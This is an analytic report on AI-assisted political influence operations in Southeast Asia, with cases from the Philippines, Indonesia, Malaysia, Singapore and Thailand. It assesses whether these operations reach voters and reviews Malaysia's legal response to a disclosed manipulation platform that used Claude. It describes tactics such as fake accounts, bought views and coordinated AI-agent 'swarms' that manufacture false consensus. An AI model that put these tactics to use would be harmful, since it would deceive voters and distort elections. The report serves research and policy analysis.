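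Google also tracks a pro-China operation that it calls Dragonbridge and other investigators call Spamouflage. A Google spokesperson quoted in BusinessWorld said in early 2026 that Dragonbridge had become more assertive in Asia and that its targets included the Philippine administration.

Foreign and domestic campaigns overlapped. Pro-Duterte influencers and accounts traced to China both spread the drug video, according to the Influence Industry Project. Pro-Duterte bloggers told a congressional inquiry that some of them had attended a state-sponsored training seminar in Beijing, though this doesn't prove that China directed their later posts. A senator also accused the Chinese embassy of hiring InfinitUs Marketing Solutions, a Metro Manila firm, to run trolls, which the firm denied.

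### Indonesia

Indonesia's buzzers worked for both sides in the 2019 presidential election, according to Open Forum. Before the February 2024 election, some took part in a campaign against Rohingya refugees in Aceh province. Posts claimed that the refugees threw away donated food and stole from villagers, and the campaign also targeted candidates who had expressed support for the refugees. In December 2023, a mob attacked a refugee shelter in Aceh.

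*Tackling the Disinformation Ecosystem* presents the attack as the culmination of this campaign. The order of events is consistent with that view, but it does not show how many of the attackers had seen the posts. The evidence about who wrote the posts is unusually good, because researchers interviewed buzzers who had taken part. In the accounts of these buzzers, the homemakers, single mothers and party volunteers described earlier, AI played no role.

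The best-known uses of AI in the 2024 election were open. Besides offering the picture generator on its website, Prabowo Subianto's campaign put a chubby, AI-generated cartoon of the former general on posters and merchandise. In January 2024 Erwin Aksa, a deputy chairman of the Golkar party, which backed Prabowo, posted a deepfake of Suharto on X. The former dictator, who died in 2008, appeared to urge Indonesians to vote for Golkar's candidates. It was clear who had posted the deepfake, and few viewers could have thought that Suharto was alive.

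Other deepfakes were meant to deceive, or at least could. In October 2023 a video appeared to show President Joko Widodo giving a speech in fluent Mandarin. The communications ministry said it was altered footage of an old speech in English. In January an audio recording seemed to capture Surya Paloh, a party leader, scolding Anies Baswedan, the presidential candidate he supported. Anies's campaign called it fake, though it would have had reason to say so even if the recording were real.

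Separating paid campaigns from sincere ones remained difficult after the election. During the later protests that the Lowy Institute describes, genuine calls for workers, farmers and students to demonstrate circulated alongside the work of professional operators. A hashtag can therefore have both paid promoters and thousands of sincere users, and it isn't possible to determine which group started it from the percentage of fake accounts.

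### Malaysia

Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that many of the most active anti-opposition bots in Malaysia's 2018 election had names in Cyrillic script. The names are probably better evidence of where somebody bought the bots than of who directed them. The messages favoured the governing coalition, Barisan Nasional, but that does not show whether the coalition, a contractor or an independent supporter paid for them.

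TikTok was the main worry in Malaysia's November 2022 election. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes disinformation, conspiracy theories, more hate speech and threats of violence around the vote. It also discusses the use of cybertroopers to manufacture political support. TikTok removed more than 1,000 videos. Fulcrum reports no evidence that generative AI drove the problem. A large role is unlikely, since OpenAI released ChatGPT 11 days after Malaysians voted.

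The best evidence about AI in the state elections of July and August 2026 comes from parties' public statements about their own campaign tools. Anthropic did not connect the Malaysian platform to either election.

In November 2026, before the general election had been called, The Star reported that AI-made videos of politicians were spreading on Malaysian social media. Such videos do not always come from political opponents, as fraudsters have also used deepfakes of Malaysian leaders to advertise fake investments. To classify one of these videos as part of an influence operation, an investigator would need to know who made it or link it to other videos from the same operator.

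Chinese state campaigns are another source of political content. The research group Cyfluence, in a study for the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, attributes China's interest partly to Malaysia's position between China and the United States and its tradition of siding with neither. This gives outside powers a reason to court Malaysian opinion even when no election is near.

Chinese state-media content in Malaysia includes both openly labelled articles on sites such as Xinhua's and unattributed copies like those on Malaysia Pulse.

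### Singapore

RSIS, a graduate school of international affairs in Singapore, had warned the country about fake news sites in *Networks of Inauthentic News Sites* (2024), well before Malaysia Pulse appeared. It found that these sites mixed political material with uncontroversial articles that made them look legitimate. The sites had little traffic, but RSIS worried that a government or private client could hire the networks during an election and use fake social media accounts to bring readers to the sites.

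Several kinds of suspicious content appeared around Singapore's May 2025 election, and they do not appear to have been one campaign. The Week's *Surge in AI-generated political videos ahead of Singapore general elections* (2025) relays a CNA report on 11 potentially problematic videos, seven of which featured Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. The most widely circulated, with more than 70,000 plays, showed an AI-generated portrait of Wong with a computer-generated voice speaking Thai, under a caption saying that parliament had been dissolved. The account may have wanted only viewers, since parliament had been dissolved that day and a video in Thai is an unlikely way to try to influence Singaporean voters.

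Marketing-Interactive's *Fake social media accounts target political parties ahead of GE2025* (2025) reports that news organisations also found at least 20 fake accounts on Facebook and Instagram posting misleading material about political parties. Many were created shortly after Nomination Day on 23 April, ten days before the vote, and many used AI-generated pictures to pass as Singaporeans. CNA separately noticed a surge of negative comments aimed at candidates from both the governing People's Action Party and the opposition Workers' Party, posted by Facebook accounts it could not verify.

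Nobody publicly identified the operators. The digital ministry said it would watch for foreign interference. Meta, working from what it called "limited information", concluded that some of the accounts did not break its rules. The operators used AI to make believable faces, but one person could manage 20 accounts in an afternoon.

The clearest foreign intervention in Singapore's election involved neither AI nor fake identities. On 25 April, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs and Elections Department said in a joint statement that foreigners were trying to influence the election (MHA, 2025). The government ordered Meta to block several of their Facebook posts in Singapore, including posts by two politicians from Malaysia's Islamist party PAS, treasurer Iskandar Abdul Samad and Selangor youth chief Mohamed Sukri Omar.

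One post praised Faisal Manap, a Workers' Party candidate, and hoped he would win again. Sukri had shared a post saying that the People's Action Party's Malay-Muslim members of parliament could not be trusted. MHA later called this "a serious interference in Singapore's elections". Iskandar denied trying to interfere. He said he had written mainly for Muslims in Malaysia and had also posted a video of a People's Action Party candidate, according to The Vibes' *PAS leader denies attempt to interfere in Singapore's 2025 general election*. Everybody agreed on who had posted what, but his intention was disputed. Because he posted under his own name, this was not an influence operation as this report uses the term, even if it broke Singaporean law.

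Larger campaigns using AI video came after the election. In February 2026 CNA reported on nearly 300 Chinese-language videos from more than 30 YouTube channels. Seven in ten of the videos attacked Wong, with false claims of political infighting and threats to his position. The videos had millions of views, but the South China Morning Post noted that experts thought bots might account for some of them. YouTube closed the channels that CNA had flagged, according to Malay Mail (2026).

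In July, a CNA investigation of TikTok found a network of at least 30 accounts that had published more than 550 videos between October 2025 and June 2026. Almost all featured attractive women speaking Mandarin. More than 98 percent of the videos were AI-generated or altered, and nearly 90 percent made false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia, as Thairath's *Warning! Network Using AI-Generated Beautiful Women Spreads Fake News Targeting Multiple Countries* (2026) reports.

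The videos often began with real news. One used the closure of an ExxonMobil plant as evidence of Singapore's decline. Another described an invented trip by the foreign minister to beg China and Indonesia not to open a shipping route that would bypass Singapore's port. The videos on Malaysia discussed race, one of the country's "3R" subjects, and blamed slow development on policies that disadvantaged ethnic Chinese citizens.

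CNA detected the network by comparing accounts and finding that several used the same faces, voices and scripts and posted at similar times. These similarities are good evidence that the accounts had a common producer, though weak evidence of who it was. They are also more reliable than flaws in individual AI images, which keep getting harder to spot. The videos portrayed Singapore's fortunes as depending on China, which would suit the Chinese government, but a nationalist or a business seeking clicks could make similar ones. After CNA sent its findings to TikTok, the platform closed two sample accounts for deceptive behaviour.

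These are also poor examples of election interference because Singapore's next general election is not due until 2030. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher at Nanyang Technological University, suggested that the aim was to make certain ideas familiar and weaken trust in the government. People running such a campaign would have no particular reason to wait for an election. CNA was still finding new cases in November, when its *Why Singapore is a prime target for disinformation campaigns* (2026) cited an invented secret meeting with Singapore's ambassador to Indonesia.

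### Thailand

In Thailand's 2023 election, fans campaigned online for Pita Limjaroenrat, the prime ministerial candidate of the opposition Move Forward Party. He had attracted many young supporters after the pro-democracy protests of 2020 and 2021. On X and TikTok, they compared him to a Korean pop star and coordinated the timing of their posts so that the platforms' algorithms would show the posts to more people.

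Supporters of pro-establishment candidates also used fan pages. According to the Thai researcher on the project that Sombatpoonsiri describes, they spread manipulated images and misleading information about Pita and his party through Facebook and the messaging app LINE. The researcher does not mention AI, and ordinary photo editing could have produced such images.

The project's research took place in 2024 and 2025, so it cannot show whether AI changed these methods in Thailand's next election, on 8 February 2026. The 2023 campaign provides a baseline for that vote. Enthusiastic young Thais had already produced thousands of coordinated posts without AI, so finding such posts in 2026 would not by itself be evidence of AI use.

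### Domestic or foreign, hidden or open

| Case | Who ran it | Hidden or open | Known use of AI | What the attribution rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-opposition bots, Malaysia, 2018 | Unknown | Hidden | None | Only the side the messages favoured |
| Anti-Rohingya posts, Indonesia, 2023–24 | Buzzers, including party volunteers | Partly hidden | None reported | Interviews with participants |
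| Suharto deepfake, Indonesia, 2024 | A Golkar deputy chairman | Open | Made the video | He posted it himself |
| Pro-Duterte accounts, Philippines, 2025 | Unknown | Hidden | None reported | No trace to an operator |
| High Five, Philippines, 2025 | Comm&Sense; client unknown | Hidden | Wrote comments and sales pitches | OpenAI's account records |
| Nine–emdash Line, Philippines and elsewhere, 2025 | Operators from China | Hidden | Wrote posts | OpenAI's investigation, with part of the network also found by Philstar.com |
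| PAS politicians' posts, Singapore, 2025 | Two named Malaysians | Open | None reported | They posted under their own names |
| Fake accounts, Singapore, 2025 | Unknown | Hidden | Made profile pictures | No trace to an operator |
| TikTok presenters, Singapore and Malaysia, 2025–26 | Unknown | Hidden | Made or altered the presenters | Shared faces, voices and scripts, which show coordination only |

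Investigators have named the people behind these campaigns mainly when those people posted openly, talked to researchers or used an AI company's product. Journalists and detection firms could find coordinated accounts, but usually not who owned them. This skews the record in two ways. OpenAI and Anthropic can find only operators who use their models, so the operations known from their reports will always involve AI. And a party that gives its volunteers a list of slogans by telephone may leave no evidence for outsiders to find.

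The cases include domestic operators, foreign operators and some whose origin has not been identified. Foreign campaigns tend to attract more official attention, but in Indonesia and the Philippines local operators had the audience, the languages and the most obvious interest in the result. Pro-Duterte influencers passed on even the claims about Marcos that came from China.

A study led by Sombatpoonsiri at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok poses the most serious challenge to an explanation based on AI. Researchers from Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines, who took part in 2024 and 2025, found that ordinary users, influencers and private firms now overshadow state-directed operations, and that many of these actors are open about their identities and goals. In the Philippines, for instance, Duterte's campaigns used paid influencers, but genuine, devoted fans at home and abroad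 also defended him.

The people behind campaigns like these are motivated by devotion, fear of refugees or the hope of promotion within a party, so AI-made fake accounts don't explain the campaigns. Generative AI can give a fan a flattering picture or help a buzzer draft posts faster, but most of the people in the study would probably keep posting without it. The study is weaker evidence of how common such campaigns are, because it draws on selected cases rather than a sample of all political posts in the region.

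The project also surveyed 100 experts on disinformation in 2025. More than 80 percent agreed that manipulated content deepened political and social divisions and reduced trust in election results. They considered harassment the most damaging tactic for individuals and microtargeted advertising particularly harmful to elections. But in the experiments on personalised messages, tailoring added little persuasion, so the experts may have been thinking of other harms, such as contradictory promises to different voters. The survey collected opinions and did not measure any of these effects.

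Fake accounts could still become more like the real people in the study. The network that CNA found tried to create the kind of recognisable personalities that do well on TikTok, with a face and a voice for every script. CNA connected the accounts because the operator carelessly reused faces and voices across them, but giving each account a different woman would have taken very little extra effort.

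## Do these operations reach voters or change results?

Most of the AI-assisted influence operations that investigators have found reached few real people, and nobody has shown that any of them changed the result of an election. Both findings warrant caution because investigators stop many operations early and miss others, and a small effect on votes is very hard to detect.

### How many people see the content

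Anthropic found little or no authentic engagement with most of the content from the nine influence operations it described in September 2026. The main exceptions used state media. In the Central African Republic, for example, an operator's material aired daily on an FM station, Radio Lengo Songo, and local news outlets carried it. Anthropic rated that operation Category Four on the Breakout Scale, two categories above the Malaysian platform.

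An operation can also get a fairly high rating without reaching many people. One operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories supporting the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. The stories were for livestreams aimed at rural voters. Anthropic found matching videos on several channels, which was enough for a Category Three rating, but found no evidence that the videos had reached anyone beyond those channels.

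State media do not guarantee a large audience either. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to produce a post that got about 2,000 views on Telegram. The same person spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election. Sandu's party won, though it might have won by more without those claims.

Fake news sites that few people visit might still reach voters if chatbots trained on their articles repeat the claims. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in January 2026) discusses the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of rarely visited domains. Schroeder and colleagues conclude that the network's main audience is the software that collects web pages to train AI models.

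Visitor counts would miss this kind of reach, which could become more important. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) cites a survey in which one in five American voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot. The design of the Pravda sites suggests what their operators want, but it is weaker evidence of what chatbots tell voters.

### Why the known cases may be misleading

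Anthropic can see an operator preparing an operation on Claude, but it can't see what happens once the content is on other platforms. It often bans the operator before the content has had time to reach an audience, so low engagement may reflect the timing of the ban more than the quality of the operation.

Suppose operators start 100 influence operations, ten of which would reach a large audience if left alone for a year. If AI companies stop 60 at random in the first month, they will stop about six of those ten. All 60 will look like failures, so an analyst who studied only those 60 might conclude that influence operations never work.

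Known operations could overstate or understate how effective these operations usually are, because others go undetected. Some escape notice because hardly anyone sees them, but others may do so because their fake accounts are convincing, and these could be the most successful.

Detection also depends on shared information. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who described weakening cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners before the November 2026 US midterms. When cooperation weakens, a lack of reported operations is less reassuring.

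One way around this problem is to look at operations that ran for a long time before anyone stopped them. The best-studied is the 2016 Twitter campaign by Russia's Internet Research Agency, whose staff posed as Americans. Schroeder and colleagues cite research finding that 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the campaign's content, and that it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, which those measures would not capture. The campaign had plenty of time to grow, so early removal can't explain its small audience, but it relied on human writers rather than AI.

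### What bought views can do

Artificial views, such as the million requested for Prime Minister Anwar's account, reach no voters, but they can still mislead people.

The client may be the first person these operations mislead. The seller of the Malaysian platform measured its own success through the platform's dashboards, so a politician who saw a total in the millions might renew the contract even if the operation had not gained any votes.

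Journalists can make the same mistake. If a reporter treats a million views as a sign of public interest and writes about the post, the article will spread the post's message to real readers.

Bought views may also lead a platform's ranking system to recommend the post to real users, but the system will probably stop recommending it if those users ignore it.

Buying a large number of views can visibly distort a post's ratio of replies to views. A post with 10,000 real views and 200 replies has one reply for every 50 views. After an operator adds a million artificial views, it has one for every 5,050. To restore the original ratio, the operator would need another 20,000 replies. At the 2022–23 prices that COTSI cites, these would cost about €1,000, compared with €111 for the views. Many buyers probably don't buy the replies, so a reporter may find signs of artificial views by comparing a post's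 view and reply counts.

### What happened in elections

The International Panel on the Information Environment, or IPIE (2025), a scientific organisation based in Switzerland, collected reports of generative AI use in the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024 and found at least one incident in 80 percent of them. Candidates and parties were behind 25 percent of the incidents and foreign actors behind 20 percent, but 46 percent had no known source.

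These figures measure how widely people used AI, and a country needed only one incident to count toward the 80 percent. *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, by CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil-society groups, reports a total of 215 incidents, an average of about four per country. Paid commercial actors, the group most like the seller of the Malaysian platform, were involved in about 13 of them, or 6 percent.

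IPIE classified 69 percent of the incidents as harmful based on how reports portrayed them, and acknowledged that AI's effect on a particular election is difficult to measure. Because IPIE relied on media coverage, its database was more likely to include a famous deepfake than a little-noticed network of fake accounts.

AI material made up a small share of the falsehoods that fact-checkers examined that year. CIVICUS reports that it accounted for less than 1 percent of fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms. In the United States, the News Literacy Project catalogued 945 false items about the election, of which 52, or 5.5 percent, were made with generative AI, according to the Israeli technology site CTech. Both figures are old for such a fast-moving technology. They also leave out true statements and opinions posted by fake accounts, which fact-checkers have no reason to examine.

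In March 2026 Graphika described operations around three more recent votes. Before Bangladesh's February election, Facebook users shared AI-generated videos of supposed authority figures, including a retired Pakistani officer who told people not to vote for the Jamaat-e-Islami party. Accounts linked to Spamouflage attacked candidates in the Tibetan exile community's election with articles in English and Tibetan, and 103 accounts on X posted AI-generated cartoons of the candidates.

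In the third case, in Colombia, a network of 176 fake X accounts posted links roughly every minute, day and night, before the parliamentary election in March. It promoted content both for and against President Gustavo Petro, along with some videos unrelated to politics. Graphika concluded that the network created noise that inflated the apparent reach of partisan content. Graphika called AI an essential tool in all three cases, but its only evidence in the Colombian case was that the posts contained fragments of computer code.

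Graphika did not estimate how many votes any of these operations changed, and its cases provide little evidence about voters. They are good evidence that AI helps operators work in small languages such as Tibetan. Graphika sells software for detecting such networks, which gives it a reason to emphasise the danger.

Campaigns in the 2026 US midterms spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, and 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republicans then suffered heavy losses. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the candidates most targeted by deepfakes, won the Senate race in Texas (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*).

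CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) reached a similar conclusion and extended it to foreign interference. Experts told CNA that the real harm may have been deeper divisions and less trust.

The midterm results are weak evidence about persuasion. A president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and Republicans might have lost more without the ads. Campaigns also spend heavily in races they fear losing, so AI ads could be most common in losing races even if the ads helped. Still, these ads had paid distribution, which most fake accounts lack. If $187 million worth of them had no obvious effect, a network with almost no real audience is unlikely to have done better.

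### The sceptical case

Researchers who doubt that AI will transform elections argue that demand limits the spread of falsehoods more than supply does. People mostly choose material they already agree with, so producing more falsehoods does not necessarily attract more readers or change more minds.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's review supports this with experiments on real campaigns. An analysis of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Another study exposed about 1.7 million persuadable voters to an average of 754 political ads each over eight months and found only small effects on turnout. This second result helps address the common objection that constant repetition will work even though a single message may do nothing.

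These experiments are a better guide to elections than surveys in which researchers pay people to read a message. But most took place in the United States, where many voters have firm party loyalties, and the review's argument covers only broadly democratic systems. They also tested campaigning and ads, which voters recognise as attempts to persuade them, rather than fake accounts that pose as ordinary people sharing their opinions.

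An average effect near zero could still change the result in a very close seat. In Gua Musang in 2022, the result would have changed if 82 voters, or 0.17 percent of those who voted, had switched sides. A simple experiment would need about 1.4 million people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that small. The sceptics therefore have strong evidence against large effects, but they can't rule out an effect big enough to decide a seat like Gua Musang.

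### The warning about AI swarms

Schroeder and colleagues think that coordinated AI agents could succeed where older operations failed. They attribute the limits of the 2016 Russian campaign partly to its human staff, who were expensive and slow and could test only a few approaches. AI agents could take part in many online communities for months, remember earlier conversations and adjust to whatever got a response.

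Their main concern is "synthetic consensus", a false impression that most people agree. When a hundred strangers reach the same view independently, their agreement is some evidence for it, but a hundred comments written by one operator are no more evidence than one comment. Readers who can't tell the difference will give the view too much weight. In Malaysia, an operator could have agents pose as Malay, Chinese and Indian voters to make an unpopular proposal appear to have support in all three communities.

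Sceptics think people's loyalties and interests largely determine what they want to read and believe. Schroeder and colleagues challenge this argument about demand because they think people also take cues from their peers, in which case fake peers could create new demand.

Research cited in the Knight First Amendment Institute's review partly supports the sceptics. It found that repeating a claim did not make it more believable when people distrusted its source. But the experiments did not test sources that earned people's trust before pushing a claim, as a swarm of AI accounts would try to do.

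Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend on how platforms rank posts and whether users move to smaller groups or more reliable news outlets. They have found no clear evidence of such swarms at scale, so the failures of past operations do not test their warning about swarms. Those failures are evidence against the idea that AI-written posts are enough on their own.

The two views lead to different predictions.

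| What to measure | If the sceptics are right | If the warning is right | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people's exposure to fake accounts as AI improves | It stays low, however much the accounts post | It rises, especially inside established communities | Platforms' view records, without automated traffic |
| Beliefs about what other people think | They barely change | They shift towards the operator's position before people's own opinions do | Repeated surveys in communities with and without fake accounts |
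| Opinion after a platform removes a network | It stays the same | It moves back, at least partly | Surveys before and after removals on different dates |

Both sides expect the number of fake accounts and AI-written posts to rise, so counting them would not settle the disagreement. The platforms hold the most useful data, but CIVICUS notes that Meta published only limited figures for 2024 and that other social media companies did not report the full extent of deepfake disinformation.

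A proper experiment would also raise an ethical problem. Researchers would learn most if a platform removed some networks immediately and left others, chosen at random, running for a few more weeks. During an election campaign, the platform would be knowingly letting somebody deceive voters. Comparing networks that platforms happened to remove on different dates would be less reliable but easier to defend.

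### Harms that do not appear in vote counts

One risk of influence operations is that people stop believing accurate information. A meta-analysis covering more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, cited in the Knight First Amendment Institute's review, found that people were good at telling false news from true but tended to be too sceptical of true news. Similarly, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that social media users were more likely to mistake real images for AI-generated ones than the reverse, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Images and Deepfakes Had Little Effect on 2024 Elections* (2024).

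Politicians can take advantage of this by dismissing real evidence as fake, which researchers call the "liar's dividend". In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated. When Anies Baswedan's campaign in Indonesia dismissed the Surya Paloh recording, most voters had no way to check. As AI gets better at imitating voices, that defence will become more believable, whether or not it is true.

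Exposing an operation can add to the distrust. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may welcome exposure because it makes people doubt everything they read. Investigators can still publish their findings, but this is a good reason to report how few people an operation reached along with how many accounts it had.

Election officials are another target. Graphika found fabricated videos in Bangladesh that accused the election commission of stuffing ballot boxes before the vote. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Larry Norden of the Brennan Center, an American legal institute, said that misinformation had led to threats of violence against election officials and that AI was part of the problem. A false claim of fraud could be especially damaging in a seat as close as Gua Musang, because the losing party's supporters would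 already find the result hard to accept.

Smears can harm their targets even when they are unlikely to change an election's result. One AI-generated ad in the US midterms showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11", according to Xinhua. International IDEA's *Artificial Intelligence and Information Integrity* reports that AI-generated abuse in Brazil and Mexico in 2024 disproportionately targeted women and LGBTQIA+ candidates. Such abuse may drive people out of politics or deter them from entering it.

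The evidence for these wider harms is mostly individual cases and expert opinion. Trust in governments and the media was falling in many countries before generative AI, so a further fall would not by itself show that AI was responsible. But some of these harms are easier to study than effects on votes. Researchers could ask people who decided against standing for office whether online abuse influenced their decision, and survey Malaysians' trust in the Election Commission before and after GE16.

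## What have governments in the region done?

By late November 2026, Malaysia's government had asked Anthropic for more information about the election-manipulation platform but announced no findings. Malaysian law could punish parts of the operation, such as false dossiers meant to harass a politician, but it barely covers bought views or fake accounts that post praise. Several neighbouring countries have rules on AI in elections, though most deal with deepfakes or with what candidates publish under their own names.

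### Malaysia's response

The MCMC responded on 11 September, the day after Anthropic's disclosure. It denied any part in the operation and said it would study Anthropic's report and seek explanations from the parties concerned. According to the statement Haizan quotes, it would then choose a response within its powers, possibly with other agencies.

The same day, Neow Choo Seong, who speaks for MCA Youth and Barisan Nasional, called on the MCMC, the police and the agency CyberSecurity Malaysia to investigate jointly and identify the network's backers, The Straits Times reported. He also called for a law against deepfakes, coordinated disinformation and astroturfing (campaigns that pose as grassroots opinion), and for a public account of the safeguards Malaysia already had.

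Neow also asked why a private company had found the operation before the authorities did. One reason is that Anthropic could see what the operator asked Claude to do, which no regulator can. But the fake accounts and Malaysia Pulse were on the public internet, where the authorities could have looked for them.

On 12 September Azalina Othman Said, speaking as UMNO's information chief, warned about fake comments and asked for even-handed enforcement. "The law cannot have one measure for friends and another for opponents," she said, according to The Straits Times. Four days later, *Siasat segera siapa biayai operasi politik AI* (Abd. Halim, 2026) reported another call for the government to find out who had financed and directed the operation.

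On 4 November, The Star's *MCMC quizzing Anthropic on voter manipulation claim, says Fahmi* (2026) reported that the MCMC was seeking information and clarification from Anthropic. The Communications Ministry told Parliament the same in a written reply on 17 November. Tjekdet reported that the ministry would consider follow-up measures after hearing from the company and mentioned a planned AI law.

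Deputy minister Teo Nie Ching had no progress to report on 23 November. When opposition MP Wan Saiful Wan Jan complained that she had given the same answer on 11 November, she replied, "I can only provide an answer if there are new developments," according to Morden. She also told MPs with evidence of AI manipulation involving Anwar's accounts to submit it to Parliament or the MCMC, according to The Star's *Report AI political manipulation, Teo tells MPs* (2026).

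By then 74 days had passed since the disclosure, more than five times the length of Malaysia's last general election campaign. The MCMC had good reason to ask for Anthropic's records, but it did not need them to ask X about the fake accounts or to check the technical indicators Anthropic had already published.

### What Malaysian law covers

Malaysia has no single law against influence operations, so investigators would have to match each part of the operation to a different offence.

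| Law | Latest known status | What it might reach | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | In force | False dossiers sent online to harass somebody | Bought views, praise, accurate news under invented bylines |
| Online Safety Act 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Posts that stir up racial or religious hostility on large platforms | Fake popularity, and possibly X |
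| Cybercrimes Bill 2026 | Awaiting royal assent in July 2026 | Deepfakes and forged digital documents | Invented people who post opinions |
| Election Offences Act 1954 | In force | False statements about candidates | Most activity long before an election |
| AI Governance Bill | Still in preparation in November 2026 | Reports of misuse by AI developers | Manipulation that breaks no other law |

The Communications and Multimedia Act is the MCMC's main tool. Section 233 makes it an offence to send false, menacing or grossly offensive content online with intent to annoy, abuse, threaten or harass someone. Since February 2025 the maximum penalty has been two years in prison and a fine of RM500,000. A fabricated dossier about an opposition politician could meet that test if the operator sent it to anyone. A fake account's post praising the prime minister probably would not, because nobody intends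 such a post to harass him. Buying views probably would not either, because a view contains no message.

Later changes to the Act may not help much. Newswav's *Malaysia strengthens online governance, digital infrastructure, and media oversight* notes that Section 233 now also covers content meant to defraud. A politician who paid for fake engagement believing it was real might count as a victim of fraud, but voters would find it harder to argue that they were defrauded. APNIC's *MCMC Proposal* describes a June 2026 consultation on giving the MCMC authority over the country's internet addresses. That authority might not help against the Malaysian platform, because its software kept changing its addresses and many of them may have been foreign.

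The Online Safety Act puts duties on platforms rather than users. Its list of harmful content includes child sexual abuse material, financial fraud, harassment, incitement to violence and content that may promote hostility between groups. The last category could cover posts about race and religion, but Anthropic published none of the operation's targeted messages, so outsiders cannot check whether they would qualify. The Act does not cover private messages, which excludes much of what Malaysians share on WhatsApp.

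The Act may also not apply to X, where the operator ran its fake accounts. Malaysia treats social media and messaging services as licensed only if they have at least eight million users in the country, according to The Sun Malaysia. When this licensing system began in January 2025, the MCMC said X had claimed to have fewer users and that the regulator was checking the figure.

Malaysia's Parliament passed the Cybercrimes Bill in July 2026. Bernama's *Dewan Rakyat Approves Cybercrimes Bill 2026* (2026) describes 61 clauses, including offences for deepfakes and manipulated intimate images. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Cybercrimes Bill 2026* (2026) reports that the upper house approved the bill on 20 July. The bill, which would replace a computer crimes law from 1997, was then awaiting royal assent, according to Universiti Malaya's *Prof. Ainuddin in South China Morning Post* (2026).

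Another summary by Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026), a Malaysian law firm, lists AI-generated misinformation and identity theft among the bill's targets. But the Malaysian platform mostly seems to have invented people rather than stolen real people's identities. The bill's forgery offence might suit the dossiers better, since the operator made them look like intelligence reports. As Fulcrum points out, prosecutors would also have to prove intent, purpose and consequence. Proving a consequence would be hard if, as Anthropic found, the content never reached a real audience.

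The Election Offences Act covers bribery, undue influence and false statements about candidates, as SAYS's *What You Cannot Post Online During An Election* explains. It also prohibits stirring up hostility between races to win votes. However, Anthropic did not link the platform to a particular election, and a politician smeared a year before polling day may not yet be a candidate. The Act does not mention AI, but it can still cover false statements about candidates that Claude wrote.

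Malaysia's data protection law also has gaps. The operator held millions of voter records, but the Personal Data Protection Act covers only commercial transactions, exempts the federal and state governments, and generally does not apply to data processed entirely abroad. A company in Istanbul could therefore profile Malaysian voters largely outside the Act's reach.

### What the planned AI law would add

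Malaysia's AI Governance Bill has moved slowly. According to Fulcrum, digital minister Gobind Singh Deo said in November 2025 that it was nearly complete. Bernama's *Digital Ministry Drafting AI Governance Bill To Combat Deepfakes* (2026) reported that in February 2026 he expected to bring it to Parliament that year. But the public consultation opened only on 10 July, before formal drafting had begun, and on 17 November the Communications Ministry said the bill was still being prepared.

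Malaysia's proposed AI Governance Bill, as summarised in Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026), would apply to AI systems sold, put into service, designed, developed or used in Malaysia, and to systems run from abroad for users established there. It would ban any system developed or deployed with intent to cause harm.

The ban's definition of harm is weak on elections. The consultation paper lists four kinds of harm: death, bodily injury, unlawful loss of a fundamental liberty under the constitution, and a breach of any written law. Malaysia's constitution does not include the right to vote in its chapter on fundamental liberties, so unless the drafters change the list, the ban would mainly cover election manipulation that another law already prohibits. For example, if buying a million fake views is legal, doing it with AI would probably remain legal.

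The proposed duty to report incidents looks more useful. Developers and the organisations that deploy AI would have to report misuse that causes or could cause harm, including near misses, and a new AI authority could then investigate. If the duty had applied here, Anthropic might have had to report directly to the Malaysian authorities, and the MCMC might not have had to wait through the autumn for a reply. But the duty would depend on the same definition of harm.

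The bill would also exempt systems used solely for national defence or security. The Malaysian platform posed as a supplier of defensive cyber intelligence. A state agency that bought a similar product could try to claim the exemption, and outsiders would struggle to check how the agency used the product.

### A foreign seller, an unknown client and a short campaign

Malaysian law can apply to people abroad, but Malaysian police cannot search an office in Istanbul. They would need Turkey's help, and countries often help only if both treat the conduct as a crime. The Cybercrimes Bill could make such help easier to get because it aims to bring Malaysian law into line with the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty whose members, including Turkey and the United States, help one another obtain computer evidence. Even so, a treaty request about fake views would be weak if neither Malaysia nor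 the country it asked had made buying them an offence.

Malaysia can act more quickly against what an operator puts online. The MCMC can block a fake news site or ask a platform to remove accounts, which could limit the damage in Malaysia but would not stop the seller from registering another domain. Malaysia can also restrict access to an AI model, as it did temporarily in January 2026 with Grok, xAI's chatbot, but that would not affect somebody who uses the model in Istanbul.

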